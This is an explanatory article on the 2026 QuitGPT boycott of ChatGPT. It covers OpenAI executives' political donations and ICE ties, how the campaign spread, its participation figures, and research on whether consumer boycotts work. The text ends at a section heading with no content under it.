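# QuitGPT: the 2026 boycott of ChatGPT over OpenAI's political ties

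## What is QuitGPT, and how large was ChatGPT when it began?

QuitGPT is a boycott campaign that asks people to cancel their paid ChatGPT subscriptions, delete the app and use other chatbots. A group who call themselves democracy activists started it in late January 2026. They had two main complaints about OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million to the main political committee supporting Donald Trump, and the US immigration enforcement agency ICE was screening job applicants with a tool that ran on an OpenAI model. The boycott grew much larger after OpenAI signed a contract with the Pentagon at the end of February, as Euronews (2026) reported on 2 March.

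The campaign's demand is narrower than its complaints. In early February, QuitGPT promised on its website to end the boycott once OpenAI's executives committed to stop all donations to Trump, Republicans and the technology industry's political committee. Two weeks later, the organisers had changed the heading above that promise from "Stop Buying Elections" to "Stop Funding ICE and Authoritarianism", but not the promise itself. On those terms, OpenAI could end the boycott without giving up any government work.

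QuitGPT's organisers encourage people to switch to other chatbots rather than give up AI. Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral* reported in February that they were steering people towards Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and open-source chatbots. By September they were also running a second campaign, QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future*. It asks politicians to refuse money from Leading the Future, a political committee that AI executives and investors fund to oppose candidates who favour strict AI regulation.

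### ChatGPT and its maker in February 2026

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, answers questions and carries out tasks that people describe in ordinary language. On 27 February 2026, about a month into the boycott, OpenAI reported in *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly active users (people who use it at least once a week) and more than 50 million consumer subscribers. Over 9 million more people used it through paid business accounts. A year and a half earlier, it had about 200 million weekly users, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge* (2026). OpenAI has since passed 1 billion active users, CTV News reported.

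About one user in eighteen was therefore a consumer subscriber, and most of the people QuitGPT wanted to reach had no subscription to cancel. The figures also suggest that a boycott would have to be large before anyone outside the company could see it. One per cent of subscribers is half a million people, and one per cent of weekly users is nine million. Because OpenAI publishes its total only as "more than 900 million", a million people could have stopped using ChatGPT altogether in February without changing the published figure.

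In the same announcement, OpenAI said that January and February were on course to be its best months ever for new subscribers. This weakens any claim that the boycott was already hurting the company, but doesn't rule it out, because OpenAI gave no figure for cancellations, which could also have been unusually high. The announcement also came too early to reflect the reaction to the Pentagon contract.

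ChatGPT had a free version and three paid plans for individuals, with US prices that the company listed in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go, now available worldwide* (2026):

| Plan | US price per month | Price over a year | What it offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | $0 | Basic use with limits on messages, uploads and images |
| Go | $8 | $96 | Ten times the free limits |
| Plus | $20 | $240 | Stronger reasoning models and a coding agent |
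| Pro | $200 | $2,400 | The most powerful model and early access to new features |

ChatGPT Go launched in the United States on 16 January, about two weeks before the boycott. OpenAI said at the same time that it would soon test advertisements in Go and in the free version. Free users had until then brought in no money directly, but once they were shown advertisements, OpenAI would lose a little revenue whenever one left.

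Cancellations are hard to convert into dollars because the plans' prices vary so widely. Losing one Pro subscriber costs OpenAI as much as losing 25 Go subscribers, and the company did not say how many of its 50 million subscribers were on each plan. Anyone who multiplies cancellations by $20 is assuming that everyone who left was on Plus.

OpenAI is a private company, meaning its shares do not trade on a stock exchange. Sam Altman is its chief executive, and Brockman, a co-founder, is its president. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people across most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to pay for larger-scale research, and that subsidiary became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. This kind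 of company must pursue a stated mission and weigh interests besides those of its shareholders. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26 per cent of the corporation and appoints its board. Microsoft owns about 27 per cent, and employees, former employees and other investors hold the rest.

Coverage of the boycott often shortened this history. For instance, TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* said OpenAI switched from nonprofit to for-profit in 2025. The for-profit arm was already six years old by then, and the nonprofit still formally controls it. The campaign also takes up the separate question of whether that control keeps the company to its original mission.

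OpenAI also loses money. It took in about $13 billion in 2025 and hopes to make a profit by 2030, according to RTTNews. TechSpot put its 2025 operating loss at $20.92 billion, up from $8.78 billion the year before. QuitGPT claimed on its website that the company was losing three times what it earned, and offered this as a reason to think a boycott could work. The 2025 operating loss was about 1.6 times revenue. The ratio is about three only if the net loss of nearly $39 billion is used, which includes a one-time accounting charge from the change in corporate structure.

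Investors cover the gap. On the day it published its user numbers, OpenAI announced $110 billion in new investment from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, more than eight times its 2025 revenue. The deal valued the company at $730 billion before the new money. A company with that much funding can survive a bad month for subscriptions quite easily, but it is more vulnerable to investors doubting that subscriptions will keep growing.

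### Super PACs

MAGA Inc., which received the Brockmans' $25 million, is a super PAC. A political action committee (PAC) raises and spends money to influence elections. Ordinary PACs may give money to candidates, within legal limits, but super PACs may not. According to *Types of nonconnected PACs*, by the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which oversees campaign finance, super PACs may take unlimited sums from individuals, companies, unions and other PACs to pay for "independent expenditures". These are mostly advertisements for or against a candidate, which the super PAC must produce without coordinating with any candidate's campaign.

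Super PACs date from 2010, when the Supreme Court allowed companies and unions to spend without limit on elections and another court ruling made this type of committee possible. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections*, they may not give money directly to federal candidates or parties, and they must report their donors to the FEC.

The Brockmans, not OpenAI, gave the $25 million, and they gave it to MAGA Inc., which is not allowed to pass it on to Trump. It is still fair to call it money in support of Trump, because MAGA Inc. exists to support him. The public knows about the gift because of the disclosure rule. Singh (2026), in *Trump-aligned MAGA Inc. super PAC enters 2026 with $300 million stockpile*, reported for Reuters on 2 January that the committee had raised about $102 million between 1 July and 22 December 2025, and that Brockman's donation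 was the largest. The money could be spent on the November 2026 midterm elections, in which Trump was not a candidate. The couple gave another $25 million to Leading the Future, according to NOTUS's *A New Generation of MAGA Megadonors Is Emerging*.

### ICE and the killings in Minneapolis

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests, detains and deports people who are in the country unlawfully. Customs and Border Protection, which includes the Border Patrol, polices the borders. Both agencies belong to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). In December 2025 they began a large joint operation in and around Minneapolis and made thousands of arrests.

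On 7 January 2026 an ICE officer in Minneapolis shot and killed Renée Good, a 37-year-old American, in her car. On 24 January federal agents in the city killed Alex Pretti, an intensive care nurse, also 37, who had been filming them with his phone. The administration at first called Pretti a domestic terrorist, but bystander video contradicted that account. It showed an agent taking away a handgun, which Pretti had a licence to carry, about a second before another agent fired. In early February Trump said the two deaths should not have happened (ABC News, *Minneapolis live updates*, 2026).

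An ICE officer fired in only one of the two killings, though people commonly blame ICE for both. A Border Patrol agent and a Customs and Border Protection officer fired at Pretti, ABC News reported, citing a DHS notification to Congress. Protesters across the country marched against ICE on 30 January, and QuitGPT appeared at about the same time. On its website, the campaign accused OpenAI's leaders of courting Trump "while ICE is killing Americans".

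The campaign's evidence linking OpenAI to ICE was much more modest than that sentence suggests. It concerned software that sorted the résumés of applicants to the agency, and QuitGPT did not allege that any OpenAI product had played a part in the shootings. A few months earlier, a hiring tool would probably have been a minor grievance, but in the last week of January any company with a connection to ICE had reason to worry about how its customers would react.

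### Pledging, cancelling, uninstalling and sharing

A person can take part in QuitGPT in several ways, and news reports have often treated them as one.

A pledge is a statement, usually made through a form on quitgpt.org, that someone has left ChatGPT or plans to. The campaign can count pledges but cannot verify them. TechRadar reported in February that more than 17,000 people had signed, and described them as people who had cancelled or would cancel, so the total does not show how many had already left.

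Cancelling ends a paid plan, so only subscribers can do it. Of the four acts, it is the only one that directly stops a monthly payment to OpenAI. The company knows how many people cancel but does not publish the number.

Uninstalling ChatGPT removes the app from a phone but does not end a subscription. According to OpenAI's release notes (2026), Apple's App Store or Google Play manages any subscription bought through the phone app, so a subscriber who only deletes the app keeps paying. People who delete the app can also still use ChatGPT in a web browser. Rutger Bregman, a Dutch historian who backed the boycott in The Guardian's *Quit ChatGPT* in early March, told paying users to cancel and free users to delete the app.

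Sharing a post about the boycott publicizes it and may lead other people to leave ChatGPT. The person who shares it may still use ChatGPT or may never have had an account.

The campaign's website moved from one of these meanings to another within its first weeks. On 3 February it presented its running total as the number of people who "have joined the boycott". By 17 February the total was for people who "have taken action as part of the boycott", and QuitGPT had added a footnote saying that this included people who had shared something on social media. The new wording was more honest. In early March FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* repeated the qualification, describing the campaign's 2.5 million as people who had cancelled, pledged or shared.

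In May, *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview with the organisers in the newsletter psstpsst, opened by crediting the campaign with more than four million cancelled subscriptions. Further down, the same article gave the organisers' own estimate of just over 200,000. By June the total on the campaign's website was four million, based on website signatures, share counts and what the campaign called "credible app usage data", according to Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*.

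These acts also overlap, so someone who pledges, cancels, deletes the app and posts about it may be counted more than once. The total may also leave out people who cancel for the same reasons without telling anyone.

### Timeline, January to June 2026

- **2 January:** MAGA Inc.'s year-end filing shows a $25 million gift from Greg Brockman.
- **7 January:** An ICE officer shoots and kills Renée Good in Minneapolis.
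- **24 January:** Border Patrol and Customs and Border Protection personnel shoot and kill Alex Pretti.
- **Late January:** Activists launch QuitGPT.
- **17 February:** By this date the campaign's running total includes people who only shared a post.
- **27 February:** OpenAI reports more than 900 million weekly users and 50 million consumer subscribers.
- **End of February:** OpenAI signs its contract with the Pentagon.
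- **Early March:** QuitGPT claims more than 2.5 million participants.
- **May:** The organisers estimate just over 200,000 actual cancellations.
- **10 June:** Tom's Guide reports QuitGPT's statement on OpenAI's planned share listing.

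## Who started the campaign, and how did it spread in February 2026?

Dozens of left-leaning people in their teens and twenties organised QuitGPT in late January 2026, Michelle Kim reported in MIT Technology Review on 10 February. They did not name a founder on the campaign's website. On 3 February QuitGPT was inviting other organisations to join an "organizing committee", which it described as open to all.

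In May the organisers told psstpsst that Brockman's gift to MAGA Inc. had prompted the campaign. They thought the gift should have been a huge story, given OpenAI's nonprofit origins. Friends they told about it said they would just switch to another chatbot. The organisers then made "an Instagram post or two". The first unexpectedly got 20 million views, which persuaded them to put much of their early effort into social media.

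This is the organisers' own account, and they gave it to a sympathetic interviewer. Psst.org, which publishes the newsletter, is a nonprofit that helps tech workers disclose information in the public interest. But the account fits what else is known. Reuters had reported the gift on 2 January, and several weeks later the organisers brought it to a much larger audience and suggested something people could do about it.

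News reports give different dates for the start of the campaign. The New Arab's *AI, ethics, and global conflict* (2026) put it at the start of January, while Geo News (2026) and Townhall said early February. Kim's date of late January is the most plausible, because the website was already running on 3 February and its text about ICE "killing Americans" must date from after Renée Good's death on 7 January. The New Arab's date is closer to the day the gift became public, and the campaign began to attract wide attention in early February.

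### Alfred Stephen, who cancelled but did not found the campaign

Some summaries name the wrong person as the founder. The AI Report's *Freelance Developer Launches 'QuitGPT' Campaign Against ChatGPT Subscriptions* cited an MIT Technology Review article and credited Alfred Stephen, a freelance software developer in Singapore. Stephen was a customer whom Kim had interviewed. Futurism, which drew on the same article, correctly described him as someone who joined the boycott.

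Stephen had bought a ChatGPT Plus subscription in September to speed up his work, but became frustrated with the chatbot's coding ability. Then he learned about Brockman's donation, which he called "the straw that broke the camel's back". When he cancelled, OpenAI sent him a survey asking what it could have done to keep him, and he wrote, "Don't support the fascist regime."

The AI Report also described the whole campaign, wrongly, as a response to poor service. The organisers' complaints were mainly political. Stephen had political reasons too, but he was already unhappy with the product and might have left within a few months anyway. If many people were like him, some of the cancellations that followed QuitGPT's posts would have happened without the campaign, only later.

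Others had mixed reasons too. GameRevolution's *Here's Why 'QuitGPT' Campaign is Trending* noted that people on Reddit were also making non-political complaints. On 12 February a user on X announced that they had joined the boycott and added the hashtag #Keep4o, the slogan of people who wanted OpenAI to keep GPT-4o, an older model it was retiring. QuitGPT, by contrast, cited users' distress at losing GPT-4o as evidence that ChatGPT made people emotionally dependent.

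### Instagram, Reddit and the press

Instagram gave the campaign most of its early reach. The published figures come from different people and measure different things:

| Figure | What it measures | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million views | The campaign's first Instagram post | The organisers, to psstpsst in May |
| 36 million views and 1.3 million likes | One Instagram post | MIT Technology Review, 10 February |
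| More than 17,000 people | Pledges on the campaign's website | The organisers, according to TechRadar in February |
| More than 200 million views | The campaign's social media posts over five weeks | A spokesperson, to The New Arab in April |

The posts in the first two rows are probably different, since a post with 36 million views in February could not have had only 20 million in May. But the organisers may have been remembering an early figure for the same post. The spokesperson did not say which five weeks the 200 million covered. If they began in late January, they ended around the start of March, and the total includes some of the surge of interest that followed the Pentagon contract.

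Views count how many times a post was shown, and one person can account for several. Even if all 17,000 people who signed in the first weeks had come from the post with 36 million views, that would be one pledge for about every 2,100 views. The same post got one like for about every 28 views, but liking a post takes only a fraction of a second. The campaign's reach is therefore a poor guide to how many customers OpenAI lost.

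The organisers also posted about topics other than Trump and ICE. According to The New Arab, one of their most popular posts in February was about workers in Kenya who train AI models by looking at explicit and abusive material for hours on end. The post drew on a report by the German broadcaster DW.

The campaign spread from Instagram to Reddit threads and to group chats on Signal and Discord. The organisers made it easy to pass on by including a "Copy & Share" section on their website, alongside a form for joining the boycott. The 12 February post on X reads as if it came from that section. It began "I just joined the @quitchatgpt boycott", gave the reason in one sentence and ended with an invitation and a link. Ethical Consumer, a British organisation that advises shoppers, also used some of the campaign's wording. A sentence on its page about employees leaving OpenAI because of its leadership's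 "lies, deception and recklessness" matches one on QuitGPT's website almost exactly.

Press coverage grew quickly after Kim's article. Pakistan's Geo News covered the boycott on 12 February. In South Korea, Financial News' *ChatGPT boycott spreads in the U.S* (2026) covered it on 18 February, though it mistakenly called Trump a former president. Townhall, a conservative American site, reported on the campaign in a fairly neutral tone and quoted a long passage from the campaign's website. Townhall and Futurism repeated the campaign's claim of about 700,000 supporters. OpenAI had not responded publicly when TechRadar wrote about the boycott.

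Much of this coverage was not independent. Futurism, GameRevolution and The AI Report all relied on Kim's reporting and retold Stephen's story. Other articles mostly repeated what the organisers had written about themselves. Readers in mid-February could easily have overestimated how many reporters had investigated QuitGPT.

The historian Rutger Bregman also wrote a post supporting the boycott before his column in The Guardian. Someone shared the post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can with their time and money, under the title *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT*. They disclosed that their own organisation, OneDay Health, had received free credits from OpenAI and was still using OpenAI's model in a clinical decision tool.

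### Mark Ruffalo and Katy Perry

Mark Ruffalo, an actor known for the *Avengers* films, was the campaign's most prominent supporter in February. He shared its material and urged his followers to think about the ethics of paying for ChatGPT. Tom's Guide reported that his Instagram posts had received millions of likes, and partly credited him with bringing the boycott to people outside technology forums and activist circles.

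Ruffalo told his followers that "ChatGPT's president is Trump's biggest donor" and that "their tech powers ICE", according to Townhall. Both statements overstate the evidence. QuitGPT also used the "biggest donor" line, but explained lower down on its website that the Brockmans had given the most in MAGA Inc.'s latest filing and that Crypto.com had given more over all of 2025. Most of Ruffalo's followers probably never read that explanation. ICE's use of a résumé-screening tool also doesn't mean that the technology powers the agency.

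Katy Perry's support is much more doubtful. In early March, Bregman wrote in The Guardian that Ruffalo and Perry had "thrown their weight behind" the boycott. But on 28 February, the singer had posted a screenshot of herself subscribing to Claude Pro, the paid version of Anthropic's chatbot, with the single word "done". IBTimes UK's *Katy Perry Shows Support for Anthropic as It Faces US Government Ban* treated this as support for Anthropic, which the Trump administration had just moved to ban from federal use because it would not remove safety restrictions on its AI.

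Subscribing to one chatbot is different from endorsing a campaign against another, though Perry may well have quit ChatGPT at the same time, and her post surely helped the boycott. Her post came at the end of February, after the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon had become national news, so it can't help explain how QuitGPT spread before then. When the organisers listed well-known supporters for psstpsst in May, they named Ruffalo, former congressman Jamaal Bowman and former New York mayor Bill de Blasio, but not Perry.

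### Why some organisers stayed anonymous

By 17 February QuitGPT had added to its website that some organisers had spoken publicly and others were anonymous. At a protest outside OpenAI's headquarters on 3 March, one organiser wore a cardboard robot mask and would give his name only as "The Last Friendly Robot", according to Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine*. He said he had worked in tech and knew people at the big AI companies.

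The organisers did not say on their website why they were anonymous. People who work in the technology industry, or hope to, have an obvious reason not to lead a public campaign against one of its largest companies. The organisers told psstpsst that many people in tech had thanked them and some had talked of leaving their jobs to join.

They also had a recent example of how OpenAI had treated its critics. In 2025 the company subpoenaed nonprofits that had opposed its plans, legally demanding documents or testimony. The subpoenas were part of its court fight with Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who had sued to stop its conversion into a more conventional company. At least seven nonprofits said they had received one, including the San Francisco Foundation, Encode, Ekō and the Future of Life Institute, according to The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*.

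Encode, an AI policy nonprofit, had three full-time employees. In *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*, Goldman (2025) reported for Fortune that Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, received a subpoena of his own in August 2025. A sheriff's deputy delivered it as Calvin and his wife were sitting down to dinner. OpenAI asked for all his private communications about SB 53, a California AI safety bill that Encode supported and that has since become law. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, said OpenAI had in effect demanded a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public his group had spoken to about the company's restructuring.

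OpenAI said it wanted to know who was funding its critics. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, noted that Encode had supported Musk's side in the lawsuit and said subpoenas were a standard way to gather information in litigation. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for the company, told reporters that the aim was to learn whether the groups' backers owned stakes in competitors, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. Calvin replied that Musk did not fund Encode, and accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics.

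Kwon had a point about Encode. It had filed a brief backing some of Musk's arguments, and a group that takes part in a lawsuit can expect questions about its funding. But answering them does not require a person's private messages about a state bill. Even Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great", and said he might be risking his career by saying so. Encode refused to hand over any documents, and by 10 October Calvin had heard nothing more from OpenAI.

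QuitGPT's organisers had reason to worry about this. They were telling people to switch to Claude and Gemini, so OpenAI could suspect them, too, of working for a competitor. The campaign also had sympathisers inside AI companies, and a demand like the one Johnston described could have exposed those who had spoken to the organisers in confidence. When psstpsst asked about retaliation, the organisers said they had received no explicit threats from companies as of May.

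The organisers said someone had hacked their website and taken it down three or four times. They gave no dates or technical details and accused no one in particular, but they took it as a sign that they were "upsetting someone". Psst.org published this as the organisers' own view. Without more detail, it is hard to tell whether an intruder broke into the site or someone flooded it with traffic until it stopped working. An intruder might have been able to see the details of people who signed up.

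Anonymity also made the campaign harder to trust. On the February versions of the website, the organisers named neither themselves nor any funders. There is no evidence that a competitor paid for QuitGPT, but outsiders had no good way to check, and the organisers were also asking the public to trust their figures.

### How decentralised was QuitGPT?

In February Tom's Guide called QuitGPT "decentralized", and TechRadar credited it to a "loose coalition of activists and digital organizers". These descriptions fit how people took part, since nobody needed permission to cancel a subscription, start a Reddit thread or hold a protest. By the middle of the month the organisers had replaced the invitation to join their committee with a link to a Discord group, where anyone could "brainstorm" with them. Students later started petitions at their own universities.

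The campaign's message was much more centralised. A small group ran the website, kept the running total and decided what OpenAI would have to do to end the boycott. The campaign also had a spokesperson, whom The New Arab interviewed. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) cites a figure for new Instagram followers from the account's operator. In June the group issued a statement on OpenAI's planned share listing. For their second campaign, QuitGPT's organisers brought together more than 50 organisations, including the climate group Sunrise and the progressive network Indivisible. They also linked to a press page on quitgpt.org.

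The organisers could also change the demands after people had joined. In February they asked only for an end to political donations. By May they were telling psstpsst that OpenAI must also refuse to let its AI be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons, and that they would want to verify any promise.

But the organisers had little control over when the boycott would end. They promised to "stop pushing" it, but they could not make anyone resubscribe, and many supporters had their own reasons for leaving. At the March protest, Platformer's reporter met people worried about data centres' use of water and electricity, the power of billionaires, and human extinction. If OpenAI's executives had agreed to stop their political donations, most of those people would still have had the same complaints.

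## How is cancelling a subscription supposed to change politics?

Someone who cancels ChatGPT Plus takes $20 a month from OpenAI, which brought in about $13 billion in 2025. One cancellation changes nothing in Washington. QuitGPT's organisers and their allies have given several explanations of how mass cancellations might change politics, and these aren't always consistent with each other.

### What would OpenAI have to do?

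QuitGPT originally demanded that OpenAI's executives stop making political donations. When the organisers spoke to psstpsst in May, they no longer mentioned donations to Republicans in general. By then they had added demands for the company itself, on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons (which can choose and attack targets without a person deciding).

The new demands are harder to meet and to check. Super PACs' filings would probably reveal it if executives broke a promise to stop donating, but gifts to political nonprofits that keep their donors secret would be harder to find. A ban on surveillance and autonomous weapons would limit what OpenAI could sell to the Pentagon, and outsiders rarely learn how the military uses software in classified work. The organisers said they needed "significant proof" that OpenAI had changed course, but didn't say what would count.

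### Scott Galloway's economic strike

Scott Galloway, a marketing professor at New York University and a podcast host, made the most ambitious case for cancelling. Galloway (2026), in *Resist and Unsubscribe*, called on 30 January for a month-long "economic strike" against technology companies. He wanted Trump to withdraw masked immigration agents from American cities and respect the rule of law, and he did not mention Brockman's donation. His argument has five steps:

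1. Enough people cancel subscriptions to slow the companies' growth slightly.
2. Investors, who have paid high prices because they expect fast growth, decide the companies are worth less.
3. The losses spread, because seven technology companies make up more than a third of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies.
4. Chief executives who have Trump's ear ask him to change course.
5. Trump, who ignores protests but watches the markets, backs down.

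Some evidence supports the last step. Trump paused most of his new tariffs in April 2025 after turmoil in the bond market, and in January 2026 he dropped a threat to punish European countries over Greenland after markets fell. But both times, investors were reacting to something Trump had just announced, and he could calm them by withdrawing it. If OpenAI had a bad quarter, few investors would connect it with immigration agents in Minneapolis.

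For the second step, Galloway (2026), in *Resistance Infrastructure*, pointed to Netflix, which lost $50 billion in market value in 2022 after reporting that it had lost 200,000 subscribers. That is $250,000 per subscriber, far more than any of them would have paid. The value fell because shareholders now expected Netflix to grow more slowly. A boycott could have the same effect only if investors expected it to last or spread, but Galloway had described his own as a one-month campaign.

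The first step depends on how many people cancel. Galloway thought that a 2 per cent fall in OpenAI's revenue would make a difference. He later put that revenue at $20 billion a year, so 2 per cent is $400 million, or about 1.7 million Plus subscriptions. QuitGPT's organisers estimated 200,000 cancellations in May, which is about an eighth of the subscriptions needed if everyone who left was on Plus.

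### The $248 million estimate

Galloway's campaign, also called Resist and Unsubscribe, began on 1 February. Its website linked to the cancellation pages of ten companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Netflix and OpenAI. It also asked people to avoid eight others that Galloway accused of enabling ICE, such as AT&T and FedEx.

At the end of the month, a counter on the site showed that people had withdrawn $248 million. Writing in Fortune, Stoller (2026, *Your spend as a ‘weapon’*) described this as an annual figure and noted that the magazine had not verified it. Nobody had counted cancellations. Galloway estimated the total from the number of visits to the site, assuming that 5 per cent of visitors each cancelled two subscriptions worth a combined $30 a month.

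In *The Algebra of Resistance*, Galloway (2026) reported more than 1.5 million visits by 20 February. On his assumptions, that means 75,000 people each cut their spending by $360 a year, or $27 million in total. The counter showed $248 million, about nine times as much. That figure makes sense only as an estimate of lost market value, which Galloway calculated by multiplying lost sales by ten. He wrote in the same essay that the campaign had cost the companies about a quarter of a billion dollars in market value. The estimated loss of sales was therefore about $25 million a year, and OpenAI's share was smaller still.

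Even that figure relies on Galloway's guess of 5 per cent. He chose it because many online shops turn 2 to 4 per cent of their visitors into buyers, and he thought his visitors were more determined. Some people may also have visited more than once. He asked Claude and ChatGPT how much it would have cost to attract that much traffic through advertising.

Galloway used a much larger multiple for ChatGPT alone. Investors were about to value OpenAI at more than 40 times its revenue, so he estimated that each cancelled $240-a-year subscription took about $10,000 off the company's value. He repeated the $10,000 figure in Prof G Media on 14 March, but by then he put the multiple at 34, which gives about $8,200. QuitGPT's organisers seem to have reasoned the same way. They told psstpsst that their 200,000 cancellations had reduced OpenAI's value by $1.5 billion, or $7,500 each.

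How much cancellations lower OpenAI's value depends on how investors interpret them, because investors set that value when they buy shares. A few hundred thousand cancellations among 50 million subscribers might not change the price they offer at all. But if they took the cancellations as a sign that growth was ending, they might cut their valuation by far more than $1.5 billion.

### Making an example of OpenAI

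QuitGPT's organisers had a simpler argument, which did not depend on a fall in the stock market. They wrote on their website that if they could "make an example of ChatGPT", executives at other companies would think twice before helping Trump. In May they still hoped to show every major company that customers could hold it to account. For this to work, the boycott had to hurt OpenAI visibly, and other executives had to believe that customers had left because of politics. Executives who thought OpenAI had lost customers because Claude was better at writing code would not learn to stay away from Trump.

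The two arguments also lead to different advice about where to go next. When a ChatGPT subscriber moves to Gemini, OpenAI loses a customer to Google. That suits QuitGPT, but it does little to bring down the stock market, because Google's parent company is one of the giants Galloway's plan depends on. His plan worked best if people spent less overall, and at first he told them to cancel Claude as well. On 14 March he moved closer to QuitGPT's approach and made OpenAI his main target, quoting Rutger Bregman on the importance of choosing a single opponent.

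Bregman thinks the most effective boycotts are narrow and easy. He made this argument in his Guardian column, which the Irish Examiner also ran as *Quit ChatGPT now, your subscription is bankrolling authoritarianism*. He thinks campaigns to leave Facebook failed because people would have lost their photos and contacts. Cancelling ChatGPT takes ten seconds, and he considers the alternatives just as good or better.

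Lucy Atkinson, who studies advertising at the University of Texas at Austin, had a similar doubt about Galloway's longer list. She told NPR that big technology companies are part of too many daily activities for most people to give them up, according to MediaPost's *#QuitGPT Is A Real Protest*. The MediaPost columnist had switched easily from ChatGPT to Claude but did not expect OpenAI to notice.

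Bregman's main example, the Montgomery bus boycott of 1955–56, fits only half of his rule that a boycott should be narrow and easy. It was narrow but not easy, since Black residents walked or shared cars for 381 days. It also ended with a Supreme Court ruling against segregated buses, so the bus company's losses were not the only pressure. Making a boycott easy also has a drawback, because customers who can leave in ten seconds can come back just as quickly, and OpenAI might reasonably wait for them to lose interest.

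### What have researchers found about boycotts?

Dana Fisher, a sociologist at American University, told MIT Technology Review in February that many campaigns like QuitGPT had failed, though some had worked. She thought cancelling subscriptions was unlikely to change a company's behaviour unless enough people did it.

Brayden King, a management professor at Northwestern University, said in the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research's *Do Boycotts Work?* that the typical boycott has little effect on sales. People keep buying out of habit, and those who object to a company often weren't its customers. He found that media coverage was the best predictor of a boycott's success, because it threatens the company's reputation.

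King studied 133 boycotts of 177 companies between 1990 and 2005. According to the Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011), about a quarter of them won a concession. The companies' share prices fell by an average of half a per cent after the announcement, and by 0.7 per cent for each day of national coverage. But King looked only at boycotts that major newspapers covered. Most boycotts get no such coverage, so the success rate for all boycotts is probably well below a quarter.

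By this standard QuitGPT did several things right. It chose a famous company, held protests and recruited a film star, all of which tend to attract reporters. But King found that large, formal organisations were better at getting coverage than loose groups. According to civilresistance.info's summary of an earlier paper of his, he also found that boycotts were more likely to succeed against companies that already had a damaged reputation and falling sales. OpenAI had a lot of bad publicity, but its sales were rising. Bregman and Galloway both noted that its market share had dropped from 69 to 45 per cent in a year, but a falling share does much less harm in a fast-growing market.

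King's findings also suggest that cancellations were the wrong thing for Galloway to count. If bad publicity can lower a share price without any loss of sales, a few news reports may matter more than thousands of cancellations. Galloway himself cited this research as a reason for giving so many interviews.

Other studies are less encouraging for QuitGPT. One researcher looked at boycotts started online between 2004 and 2008 and found that the stock market tended not to react, according to Reason's *People Are Calling for Fans to Boycott the L.A. Clippers*. Danye Wang, an accounting professor at the University of Iowa, examined store visits and card payments at more than 500 companies from 2018 to 2020. According to the Tippie College of Business' *Study finds consumers usually ignore attempts to make retailers behave*, she concluded that consumers rarely change a company, and that stockholders,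 suppliers and regulators may have much more power. Shopping habits may be stronger than chatbot habits, though, because switching chatbots doesn't require travelling farther.

McDonnell and Werner (2015), in *Blacklisted Benefactors*, came closest to testing QuitGPT's original demand. They found that companies' own political action committees gave significantly less after a boycott, and that politicians returned a larger share of the money. They argue that politicians seeking re-election avoid links with unpopular companies.

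This is the best evidence that a boycott can reduce political donations, but it applies poorly to OpenAI. The company has no employee-funded PAC, according to Everything-PR, and the boycott was over an executive's personal gift. MAGA Inc. also doesn't have to win an election itself. Trump's supporters might think better of a company that his opponents were boycotting.

A boycott also needs people who are willing to join. *How Do People Change Their Technology Use in Protest?* (Li, Vincent and colleagues, 2019) reports surveys of American internet users about protests against Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft. The share who said they were protesting against at least one of the five rose from 9 per cent of 463 respondents in 2017 to 30 per cent of 398 in 2019. Some of the increase may come from the wording, because the 2017 survey defined a boycott as stopping or greatly reducing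 use, while the 2019 survey included any change in use, such as installing an ad blocker.

Another 19 per cent in 2019 were interested in protesting against Facebook but had not started, and a lack of alternatives was a major obstacle. This should be less of a problem for QuitGPT, because ChatGPT has several close competitors. But about half of those already protesting against Facebook were still using it. If ChatGPT's users do the same, many people who sincerely support the boycott will keep using ChatGPT.

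### Does it matter if OpenAI loses the data?

Bregman told free users to delete the app too, because OpenAI can learn from their conversations. When users withhold their data to pressure a company, researchers call it a "data strike". *Data Strikes* (Vincent, Hecht and Sen, 2019) simulated one against a film recommendation system. It measured how often the system suggested films that people liked, and counted users who had left as getting no good suggestions.

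With everyone taking part, the system scored 77.4 per cent. The score fell to 76.7 when 30 per cent of users withheld their data but kept using the system, and to 53.9 when the same share stopped using it. Almost all of that larger fall came from having fewer users rather than from the missing data, since 70 per cent of 77.4 is 54.2.

Vincent and colleagues argue that even small drops in recommendation quality can be expensive. The 30 per cent data strike wiped out about half of the benefit of personalising recommendations. But in a dataset 20 times larger, it wiped out only 37 per cent, and users who had not joined the strike barely noticed. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, and OpenAI also trains its models on a lot of other material, so losing a few million users would probably make no visible difference to the quality of ChatGPT's answers.

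Users may have more influence over a company if they give their data to its competitors, a tactic Vincent and Hecht proposed in *Can “Conscious Data Contribution” Help Users to Exert “Data Leverage”*. QuitGPT's supporters may be doing this unintentionally when they switch to Claude or Gemini.

### Brockman's own money and OpenAI's private shares

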